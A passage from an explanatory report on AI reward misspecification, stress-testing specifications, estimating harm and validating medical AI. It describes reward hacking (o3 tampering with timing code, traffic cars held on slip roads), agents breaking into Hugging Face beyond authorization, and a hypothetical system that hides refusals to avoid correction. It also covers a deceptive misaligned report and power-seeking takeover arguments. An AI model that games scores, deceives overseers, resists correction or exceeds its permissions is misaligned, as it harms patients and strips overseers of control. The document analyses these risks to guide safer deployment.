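A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the goal. In an invented clinic, a system earns 100 points for curing a patient and 5 points for each weekly monitoring visit. After a cure, the next curable patient arrives 50 weeks later. A system that looks only one week ahead cures the patient. With the same rewards, a system that plans for the long run keeps the patient ill and under observation, because monitoring earns 5 points a week and cures average only 2.

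### Nine flawed goals in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran the founding experiment on whether trained systems behave like this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained reinforcement learning systems on nine flawed proxies and scored the results with a second formula, which they called the true reward. They made the systems more capable mainly by enlarging the neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator. In some tests they instead trained the systems for longer, allowed finer actions or supplied better information.

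They sorted the flaws into three types:

- **Misweighting.** The proxy covers the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance.
- **Wrong concept.** The proxy replaces what people care about with something different, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy measures the right thing in too few places or over too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on its motorways may push the congestion into side streets.

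In the table, a phase transition means a sudden change in a system's behaviour once its capability passes some threshold.

| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
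| Traffic | Speed counts only near the junction | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | No political cost | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Video game | A penalty for shooting | Wrong concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Wrong concept | Yes | No |

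Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, and in four of those five the change came suddenly. The clearest case is a motorway junction where the system controls some of the cars and its proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the slip road. In a hypothetical example with ten cars, everyone drives at 50 km/h if the tenth car merges. If it stays on the slip road, its passenger never gets home, but the other nine cars drive at 60 km/h and the average rises to 54 km/h.

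More capability did not always lower the true reward. In the video game, the designers rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks flew so much better that they also scored more points, which was the true reward. A few systems found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it. The count of five seems to depend on which kind of capability the researchers increased. Longer training eventually lowered the true reward with the video-game proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, although the table lists that proxy as harmless.

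The epidemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 with data from Austin, Texas. Each day the system receives test results, but not the real number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the current restrictions, which have five levels. The proxy reward balanced public health against the economy. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones and so kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues still counted this as misalignment, because their true reward included a political penalty for strict rules when few people were visibly ill.

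The insulin simulator models people with type 1 diabetes and extends an FDA-approved simulator. Every five minutes, the system receives the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. The proxy reward was based on the patient's health risk, and the true reward on the expected cost of treatment, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. Larger networks made dangerously low blood sugar less likely but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive.

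Many doctors and health officials would call both of these larger networks better. Pan and colleagues defend the cost measure as the view of a patient who struggles to pay for insulin, and unrest over early lockdowns is a real concern for a government. Still, in two of the five cases, whether the larger network counts as misaligned depends on a contestable choice about what people want. The traffic cases are more convincing, because hardly anyone wants a car to wait on a slip road forever. The systems were also small networks that learned only their simulator, so the experiment shows that phase transitions can happen, but not at what capability one would appear in a general-purpose model.

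In most cases the proxy and the true reward remained clearly correlated even after training, so a strong correlation in past records does not prove that a proxy is safe to optimise. The researchers also built detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one and flag the new one if its actions differ too much. The best detector for the epidemic simulator ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same detector scored only 57% on one of the traffic proxies. Every detector did about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one task.

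### Repairing a flawed proxy

Later researchers used the same simulators to look for remedies, but they reversed the insulin task. In their version, the flawed proxy rewards low cost and the true reward is the patient's health, so their results are not comparable with those above.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the reason people choose a proxy, which is that it goes along with the true goal in ordinary practice. They call a proxy hackable if optimising it gives a worse true result than a base policy that represents such practice. Their remedy is a penalty for departing from the base policy. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let *D* measure how far the new policy departs from it. If both gains are in standard deviations, then

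true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × (proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × *D*)

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a departure of 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If the departure is 2, the lower bound drops to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The formula does not apply if the system does something the base policy never does.

The penalty's effect depends on what *D* compares. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the choice of each action. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin at each step can look almost identical by that measure, even as the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each situation arises, including the patient's glucose levels. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

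| Policy | Epidemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Optimised on the proxy alone | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Optimised with the best penalty | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 | −43.4 |

With the penalty, the insulin system closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and a system trained on the true reward, while the epidemic system closed only 21%. Penalising each action separately did not really improve on the base policy in either simulator.

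These results are best cases, because the earlier team chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the true reward, which nobody can do in practice. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point this out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. Their own method trains the policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable of all the reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy. In both the epidemic and the insulin simulators, this produced better worst-case results than the earlier method while remaining competitive on the true reward.

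The designer must still supply the correlation, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept those with the best worst-case result, 0.7 for the epidemic and 0.9 for insulin. A variant that also uses a list of features that might matter did best when the list was right, but did worse when the true reward depended on features missing from the list, as would happen if a ministry forgot to include political cost.

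Human judgement can supply some of what the proxy lacks. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and add a learned correction:

repaired reward = proxy + correction

The system first trains on the proxy. A judge then compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates real lockdown decisions. The method changes the proxy as little as possible where the judge agrees with it, and otherwise mostly lowers the reward for the behaviour the judge disliked. The system then trains again on the revised proxy. The method matched or beat every alternative the researchers tried, usually with fewer comparisons, and the resulting policies outperformed the reference policy in all the simulators.

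The judge, however, was a program that consulted the true reward and added some random error. A human judge would have to compare whole courses of treatment, each involving 5,760 decisions over 20 days in the insulin simulator. They would also have to recognise harm on sight, which people may be unable to do when a superintelligence's plan has effects they don't understand. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimised the repaired insulin reward for longer than they had during the repair, performance eventually got worse, so the repair, like the original proxy, held only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

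### Would a superintelligence know what we meant?

An obvious objection to these experiments is that the networks in the simulators had no information about commuters or patients except a number, whereas a superintelligence would understand what people wanted. On this view, reward hacking happens because systems are too simple to understand their instructions, and it should disappear as they improve.

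The objection is partly right, because language models do learn much of what people mean from human writing. But understanding an intention can mean either recognising a good outcome or being able to write down a goal that leads to one, and a system that can do both may still not act as intended.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling*, tested the first two abilities with Google's Gemini 3. They told the model that an insulin system's goal was to keep health risks low and had it write the reward formula. They then measured how closely the formula's ranking of 500 recorded runs matched the true reward's ranking, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

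| What Gemini 3 received | Formula it wrote directly | Formula learned from its comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the goal | 0.16 | Not tested |
| A description that a careful person might write | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| A very detailed description, based on the true formula | 0.21 | 0.84 |

For the last column, the model first helped to design a list of measurable features. It then chose between pairs of imagined outcomes, and a program worked out the weights from its choices. So the same model could recognise better outcomes fairly reliably and still write a poor formula for them. The direct scores are uncertain, with standard errors of 0.17 to 0.29 over three runs, but the gap between the two methods is large. The gap did not appear for every goal. Gemini 3 wrote a good formula directly when the aim was to limit cost and the risk of death, and for one of the traffic goals neither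 method scored above 0.20, even with the most detailed description. A future model may write much better formulas. For now, a ministry that asks a model to write a reward from its wishes should test it as rigorously as one written by hand.

A system may know what was intended and still not act on it. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model to get high scores from a small, unreliable scoring model, and used a larger model's scores as the true reward. Without a penalty, the median true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16. Such training eventually leads language models to write nonsense, even though they have learned from much sensible prose.

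Tests of frontier models support the same conclusion. METR, an organisation that evaluates them, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, for example by tampering with the code that timed its program. When METR asked the model ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intention, it answered no every time. On a larger set of tasks, o3 cheated in less than 1% of runs. METR suspected that o3 cheated more on the first set because it could see the whole scoring function. These results suggest that a frontier model does what people ask most of the time, which supports the objection, but that this can change when the model can get a better score by cheating.

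A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated independently and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Judging by their abilities, the agents could very likely have worked out that nobody wanted them to attack an outside company. A medical system that put the same effort into studying how its auditors measure success could do a lot of harm while its scores rose.

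These were research and hacking tasks, in which developers train models heavily against automatic scores. A system that mostly follows written instructions in a clinic may hack much less. The evidence shows that better understanding has not reliably removed the behaviour so far, but it does not show that a superintelligence would ignore what people meant.

Even a system that sincerely acted on people's intentions would be hard to limit. If it departs from the written rule whenever it concludes that people meant something else, no written rule binds it. A benefits system might decide that parliament never meant to pay a certain group. Even if it were right about what the politicians privately wanted, those wishes are not the law. It would be safer for the system to report that the instruction and the apparent intention conflict, and to keep following the rule until someone with the power to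 change it has answered.

### A procedure for stress-testing a specification

The approver can test for these failures before the system makes any real decision. People who did not write the specification should run the test, because an author is likely to overlook the same omission twice.

1. **List what the proxy leaves out.** Go through the three types of error and ask what the world would look like if the system drove each omitted thing to its minimum. For the intensive care unit that turned patients away, this means asking what happens to the people it refuses.
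2. **Agree on the real measures in advance.** Use several, chosen by people who disagree. In the epidemic simulator, one version should include political cost and another should leave it out, so that a dispute about values doesn't look like a technical result.
3. **Record how current practice scores on every measure.** A system that does worse than this on what people care about has failed, however well it does on the proxy.
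4. **Give the same specification to a series of increasingly capable systems.** Vary the training time, the available actions and the information as well as the size of the model. Extend the series as far as possible beyond the system that will be in use.
5. **Search for the worst plan that scores well.** Ask a strong model from another developer to find plans that raise the proxy and that the specification's authors would hate. Have people judge the plans without seeing the scores.
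6. **Set the instruction against the score.** Build cases in which the system can get full marks only by breaking a written rule, and count how often it does so. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, so a low count is weaker evidence than a high one.
7. **Repair the specification and start again.** Use new cases, and optimise the repaired version for longer than anyone plans to in practice.

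In an invented example of the fourth step, a health service wants a system to shorten the average wait for surgery. The service chooses the share of patients who have their operation within a year of referral as its real measure.

| System | Average wait | Operated on within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 20 weeks | 88% |
| Small model | 18 weeks | 89% |
| Medium model | 15 weeks | 91% |
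| Large model | 7 weeks | 70% |

The large model has learned to remove anyone who misses a single phone call, although the first three rows alone would lead a reader to expect it to reach about 93%. Tests that stopped at the medium model would have missed this behavior, and even tests that include the large model may miss what a superintelligence would do. A failure is therefore good reason to withhold authority, but a pass is evidence only about systems up to the capability tested.

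The health service could change the proxy so that patients removed from the list still count as waiting. The large model might then offer them dates at a hospital 300 kilometres away and record each refusal as the patient's choice. That plan would satisfy the new rule, and the testers would find it only by running the whole series again.

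## Estimating the harm if the specification is wrong

A specification that passes every stress test may still contain an error, so the approver also needs to estimate how many people such an error would hurt, and how badly.

### Five things to estimate

Suppose a health service wants a system to make 100,000 treatment decisions a day. A flaw in its goal harms 1 patient in 500, and staff find the flaw after 30 days and stop the system at once. By then it has harmed 6,000 people:

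100,000 × 1/500 × 30 = 6,000

That total treats a rash and a death alike, so the approver should break it down.

| What to estimate | In the invented example | Where a figure can come from before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 60 deaths, 540 permanent injuries, 5,400 temporary injuries | Clinicians' judgement of the worst plans found in stress tests |
| People harmed per day | 200 | Planned caseload and the failure rate in tests |
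| Time to detection | 30 days | Past faults in similar systems |
| Reversibility | Staff can trace and treat 4,320 of the temporary injuries | A rehearsal of a recall |
| Who bears it | Half of those harmed come from the poorest fifth of patients | Test results for each group |

The average risk of harm is 1 in 500, but the risk can differ widely between groups. The system makes 3 million decisions in 30 days, 600,000 of them about the poorest fifth of patients. If 3,000 of those patients come to harm, their risk is 1 in 200, while everyone else's is 1 in 800.

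Nobody knows these figures in advance, so it is better to use a low, a middle and a high value for each. The errors multiply, so if the caseload, the failure rate and the detection time are each three times their expected values, the harm is 27 times as large as expected.

Detection can take far longer than 30 days. British family doctors use a formula called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. In April 2016 the software company TPP found that its version had been misreading codes in patients' records, and David Geddes, an NHS official, warned doctors in a letter that scores since 2009 might be wrong. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reports that the error affected about 100 patients in each of 2,600 practices. Some scores were too high and others too low, although the regulator, the MHRA, judged the overall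 risk to patients low. If the invented flaw went undetected for seven years, it would harm about 511,000 people. It could well go undetected that long, because a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would see one harmed patient every 25 days and might attribute the harm to bad luck.

An estimate can also be much too high. In May 2018 English health officials announced that 450,000 women had missed their final invitation to breast screening, and Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) reported an estimate of 135 to 270 shortened lives. Officials later cut the number of women to 174,000 and then to 122,000 (National Audit Office, 2019). In December 2018 a review put the number at about 5,000, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. review finds only 5K women missed breast screening*.

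The officials had measured the programme against the wrong rule. The health minister Steve Brine told parliament in *Independent Breast Screening Review* (2018) that the upper age limit had been ambiguous since 1988, and that a 2013 specification meant to clarify it had accidentally changed it. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that nobody had checked whether the computer programs matched the new specification. Before a system starts, an approver should therefore write down who would count as harmed.

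The harm rate can also rise after launch. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a system that only gives advice gains influence as its users stop second-guessing it. Suppose bad advice would harm 400 people a day if everyone followed it. If half of users follow it at launch, it harms 200 a day. Once 95% follow it, it harms 380, although the advice is no worse. Checking only at launch how much damage each answer can do would miss this increase.

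### Why one system's errors arrive together

Human doctors might do just as much harm, though their mistakes would be distributed differently. If 5,000 doctors each make 20 decisions a day and harm 1 patient in 500, they also harm 6,000 people in 30 days.

If all 6,000 patients asked another doctor, and the doctors' mistakes were independent, only about 12 would get a second harmful decision. The real number would be higher, because some cases are hard for everyone. But if every hospital used the same system, all 6,000 would get the same harmful decision again. Researchers call this dependence on one model algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that it weakens the protection people get from trying somewhere else and can concentrate harm on the same people.

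Relying on a single system also makes the total harm less predictable. Suppose 5,000 doctors each see 20 patients a day, and each doctor has an independent 1% chance of a bad habit that harms a fifth of their patients. About 50 doctors will have the habit, and together they will harm roughly 200 people a day, rarely fewer than 140 or more than 260. If a single system treats the same patients and has the same 1% chance of the same fault, there is a 99% chance that the fault harms nobody and a 1% chance that it harms 20,000 people a day. The average is 200 a day in both cases, but a health service can plan beds and compensation for 200 injuries a day and probably can't for 20,000.

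Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think people worry too much about monoculture. In hiring, their main example, the number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm changes who is left out but not how many. The same reasoning applies to donated kidneys or places in social housing, but not to a diagnosis or a benefit that everyone who qualifies should get, because one faulty threshold can then exclude people without letting anyone else in. Hedden and Raghavan accept that diverse algorithms can pool more information and have an advantage when decisions depend on a fixed threshold. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every result comes from one ranking.

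The best argument for a single system is that engineers can correct it everywhere at once, whereas nobody can retrain 5,000 doctors that quickly. Over a year, the doctors in the first example would harm 73,000 people, while a system repaired after 30 days would harm 6,000.

Buying from several suppliers helps less than it seems to, because their models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. This comparison exaggerates how unusual the agreement is, since people are also drawn to tempting wrong answers. But more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

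Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the difference may not all be error.

### The kinds of harm

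| Harm | How a specification error causes it | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Injury and death | The proxy omits a danger or misjudges who benefits | Simpler deployed systems, simulations |
| Unequal treatment | The proxy is less accurate for some groups | Simpler deployed systems |
| Overridden consent | A refusal lowers the score, so the system works around it | Thought experiments |
| Wrongful loss of income or liberty | The system counts money recovered or crimes prevented but not false accusations | Simpler deployed systems, for income |
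| Loss of human skill | People stop practising what the system does | Early studies of doctors who use AI |
| Entrenchment of those in control | The system serves its controllers, who then refuse to correct it | Historical comparisons |
| Gradual loss of public influence | Institutions stop needing people and drift away from their interests | Argument |
| Loss of control | Correction would lower the system's score, so it resists | Formal models, tests of frontier models |

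The evidence gets weaker towards the bottom of the table, while the possible damage grows. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare scandal showed that a bad rule can take people's income, but no one has documented an AI system that permanently took power from a society.

Overridden consent is easy to leave out of an estimate of harm because the patient may be healthier afterwards. If a system hides an alternative treatment to steer a woman towards the one with the best survival rate, her health records will show a successful treatment.

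Loss of skill makes other harms harder to reverse. Suppose the service that makes 100,000 decisions a day has kept enough trained staff for only 60,000. Switching off a faulty system would then leave 40,000 people a day without a decision. If the system harms 200 people a day, managers might reasonably keep it running because stopping it would harm more.

### When those in power benefit from the error

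The 30-day example assumes that whoever finds the flaw will want to fix it, but the people who control the system may not. A government might tell a system to maintain public order, discover that it does this by obstructing the political opposition, and decide to leave the instruction unchanged.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why AI could make such a government harder to remove. Rulers need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the police and army, and those people can refuse. States funded by oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and their citizens tend to have less political influence. If AI produced most of a country's wealth and did most of its policing, its government would need the public even less. The comparison is suggestive, but existing institutions matter too, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

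Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if nobody planned it. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need their work. AI could remove the need for their work, which would also make their votes and purchases much less influential. A ministry might ask a system which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Elections would continue, but the winners would decide less and less. Companies that profited from replacing workers could use the money to influence policy, which would bring them more profit. Efforts to keep human influence in one area, such as government, would therefore face pressure from others, such as the economy.

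*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar cycle inside government. Human deliberation looks slow compared with a machine's, so officials delegate more, lose the ability to judge the results and eventually cannot challenge them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, suggests an earlier stage in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If AI-assisted work reflects human values less well, important work could drift from those values before any system acts independently.

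The evidence for the whole chain is thin. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also strike, campaign, go to court and vote governments out, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict. His objection is a good reason to doubt that the process would run smoothly to its end, but it is less reassuring about timing, because strikes and elections work best while institutions still need workers and voters. He also expects the conflict itself to cause major disruption, perhaps before very advanced AI arrives.

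Sienicki and Sienicki treat delegation as permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. An approver can apply this test by asking how long the institution would need to replace the system and who has the power to order the replacement.

### Loss of control

In the worst case, people find the flaw but cannot stop the system because it works against them. The estimate then has no end date for the harm.

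A specification error could lead a system to resist correction even if no one designed it to preserve itself. Suppose an intensive care system predicts that it will score 1,000 points next year by turning away the sickest patients. If managers correct its goal, it will admit those patients and score only 200 points under its current goal. If hiding the refusals from the managers would prevent the correction, a plan that hides them scores 800 points higher than one that reveals them and leads to the correction.

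*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that almost any goal can make self-preservation and power useful to an AI system. It cites a formal result that the best way to maximise reward, if feasible, is to seize control of the reward mechanism and protect it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) notes that such a system could resist attempts to correct it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup.

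Carlsmith breaks the argument into six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it. By 2070:

1. People will be able to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand how power works, at a cost they can afford.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy.
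4. Some deployed systems will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He put the probability of all six steps at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later, and called the first figure "highly-unstable". Small changes in the probability of each step change the total a lot. If each step had a 60% chance, the total would be just under 5%, and at 70% each it would be about 12%.

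Critics dispute several of the steps. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that whether a capable system seeks power or resists intervention depends on its goal and its constraints. A system that plans only until the end of a shift gains little by preventing a correction next month. Carlsmith himself points out that developers choose how to train a system, whereas chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved. A system would also need the means to resist successfully. A prescribing program with no money, no spare computers and no way to copy itself could mislead its managers, but they could still unplug it.

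That last objection gets weaker as a system gains authority. If a hospital cannot treat patients without the system, or a minister trusts it more than any official, the system already has some of what it would need to resist being shut down. Direct evidence is still limited. Bengio and colleagues point to experiments in which AI agents deceived people or acted to preserve themselves, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can go far beyond what anyone authorised. None of this shows that a system could defeat a determined effort to shut it down.

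### The cost of not deploying

Refusing the system leaves people with the care and government they already have. *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018) estimated that 8.6 million people a year in 137 low- and middle-income countries die of conditions that health care could have treated. About 5 million of them received poor care and 3.6 million received none.

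Estimates of deaths from medical error vary widely. *Medical error* (Makary and Daniel, 2016) suggested more than 250,000 a year in the United States, while *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) estimated about 22,000 preventable hospital deaths. Anyone who uses the higher figure to argue for deployment should explain why the lower one is wrong.

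A better decision-maker could prevent only some of these deaths, because many patients lack drugs, nurses or transport. But if it prevented 2% of the 8.6 million, a year's delay would mean 172,000 more deaths. Existing institutions also fail, so a fair estimate compares the system with them as they are. Officials and courts kept Robodebt and the Dutch recoveries going for years, and English screening ran for decades with an ambiguous age limit.

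People harmed by a delay in approving a system are harder to identify than people harmed by a faulty one. A family can often identify the system that gave a wrong dose, but can seldom prove that an unapproved system would have saved their relative. An approver who expects blame only for deaths the system causes will tend to be too cautious.

### How experts rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. They rated 24 risks, including the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

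| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers are averages of opinion, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The threshold also covers very different events, since a $100 billion loss is far more common than a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments have given chances of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but these were for much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths.

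None of the questions concerned a superintelligence with authority over patients or policy, so the ranking is only a rough guide for someone deciding whether to approve such a system. The findings on health care are closer to this case. The experts considered health care highly vulnerable to discrimination, loss of privacy and overreliance. They thought users and the public were most exposed to AI risks generally, but held developers and governments most responsible for preventing them.

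Some researchers think that catastrophic scenarios distract from harm already happening. When an open letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors replied that attention to hypothetical future AI lets companies avoid responsibility for discrimination and exploitation today. The worry is reasonable, because regulators have limited staff and a company may prefer debating distant risks to being audited now.

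Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make the opposite complaint in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, that existing rules deal with privacy and consumer safety but ignore extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, also provide some evidence against the distraction view. In their experiments with 10,800 people, reading about catastrophe did not make participants less concerned about present harms. These experiments measured public concern, but they did not measure how regulators spend their budgets. Preventing present harms and preventing catastrophe often call for the same work in a hospital, since a team that can detect a biased rule and withdraw the system within a day is also better prepared for a more serious failure.

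### How much weight to give rare, irreversible outcomes

Suppose a sound system would prevent 100 serious injuries a day, or 36,500 a year. There is a 5% chance of a flaw that harms 6,000 people before staff stop it, an average loss of 300. There is also a small chance *q* of an irreversible failure that harms 10 million. If the approver counts each person harmed in that failure *w* times, the net benefit of a year's use is

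36,500 − 300 − *w* × *q* × 10,000,000

| Weight *w* | Net benefit if *q* is 1 in 1,000 | Net benefit if *q* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,200 | 35,200 |
| 5 | −13,800 | 31,200 |
| 50 | −463,800 | −13,800 |

Two approvers who agree on every fact could therefore reach opposite decisions. One might set *w* at 1 because each victim matters equally and the death of someone waiting for treatment is also irreversible. The other might set it much higher because a disaster that ends a society's ability to correct mistakes leaves it unable to learn as it would from an ordinary disaster, and because people not yet born would suffer too.

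They would probably disagree about *q* as well, and no test can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000 for a system unlike any before it. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for careful evaluation before anyone takes a risk of extreme harm and unknown likelihood. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to follow it, although lawyers dispute the principle's exact content. The principle is a good reason not to treat an unknown *q* as zero, but it does not determine how many certain deaths from delay are worth accepting to avoid an uncertain catastrophe.

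The choice is easier if the approver can grant less authority. Suppose the system handles a tenth of the cases and staff can take over immediately. It would prevent 3,650 injuries and cause an average of 30. If this arrangement eliminated the irreversible risk, then at a *q* of 1 in 1,000 it would be better than full deployment for any weight above about 3.3. But that risk would remain if the system could influence decisions outside the cases it handles, for example by persuading the staff who are supposed to replace it.

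## Validating the system before it decides anything

A system should not decide even a tenth of the cases until developers have measured its error rate. They can do this in a series of tests, starting with those that put no patient at risk. A system that fails one test should not go on to the next.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Whether the system's answers match known results | What would have happened after a different decision |
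| Records from other sites | Whether it relies on quirks of the places where it trained | How staff will respond to it |
| Simulation | How it handles rare or dangerous situations | Anything the simulator's builders left out |
| Silent trial (live cases, but no decision takes effect) | How it copes with late and missing data | Whether patients would do better under its decisions |
| Controlled trial | Whether patients do better | Rare harms, unless the trial is enormous |

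### What past records can hide

The evaluation of the AI Clinician showed how hard it is to estimate the results of treatments that doctors never gave. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes another weakness of past records: a system can mislead people without contradicting anything they know.

In one example, doctors know that a risky treatment works for 40 of every 100 patients, but not for which ones. They give the system a new fact about each patient, which splits the 100 into a group of 40 and a group of 60. The treatment actually works for everyone in the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. A misaligned system reports that it works for two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller. Two-thirds of 60 is 40, so the report exactly matches the success rate in the doctors' records. Doctors who believe it will treat the 60 people who cannot benefit and leave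 out the 40 who can.

This is a formal model of the worst case, in which the system has accurate information and its goal is to do harm. A system with a badly specified goal might file the same report, without aiming to harm anyone, if doing so raised its score. In both cases, checking the report against old data would not expose it, but treating a few dozen patients from each group and recording the results would.

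### The models that recognised the hospital

Records from another hospital can reveal a simpler kind of error. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from a set of 158,323 collected by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

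A model trained on images from the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from both places combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 also overstated how well the model did at either place, since it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone.

The combined score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. About 91% of the pneumonia images therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would score 0.861.

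The networks could use this shortcut. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from both places, helped by clues such as the labels that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers then chose sets of images in which pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, and the pneumonia model did about as well on images from Indiana as on those from the two hospitals. When they made pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one hospital, the model's score rose on new images from those two hospitals but not on those from Indiana.

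The Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the score there is imprecise, and the drop from familiar to unfamiliar hospitals was not statistically significant in two of the five comparisons. The main finding still matters for more capable systems, which would probably recognise hospitals even better. They would have less need to use this as a shortcut for diagnosis, but nobody could tell from a high score at familiar hospitals whether they had.

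### The Epic sepsis model

In the pneumonia study, the researchers caught the problem before anyone used the models on patients. But hundreds of American hospitals were already using a sepsis model when independent researchers published an evaluation of it.

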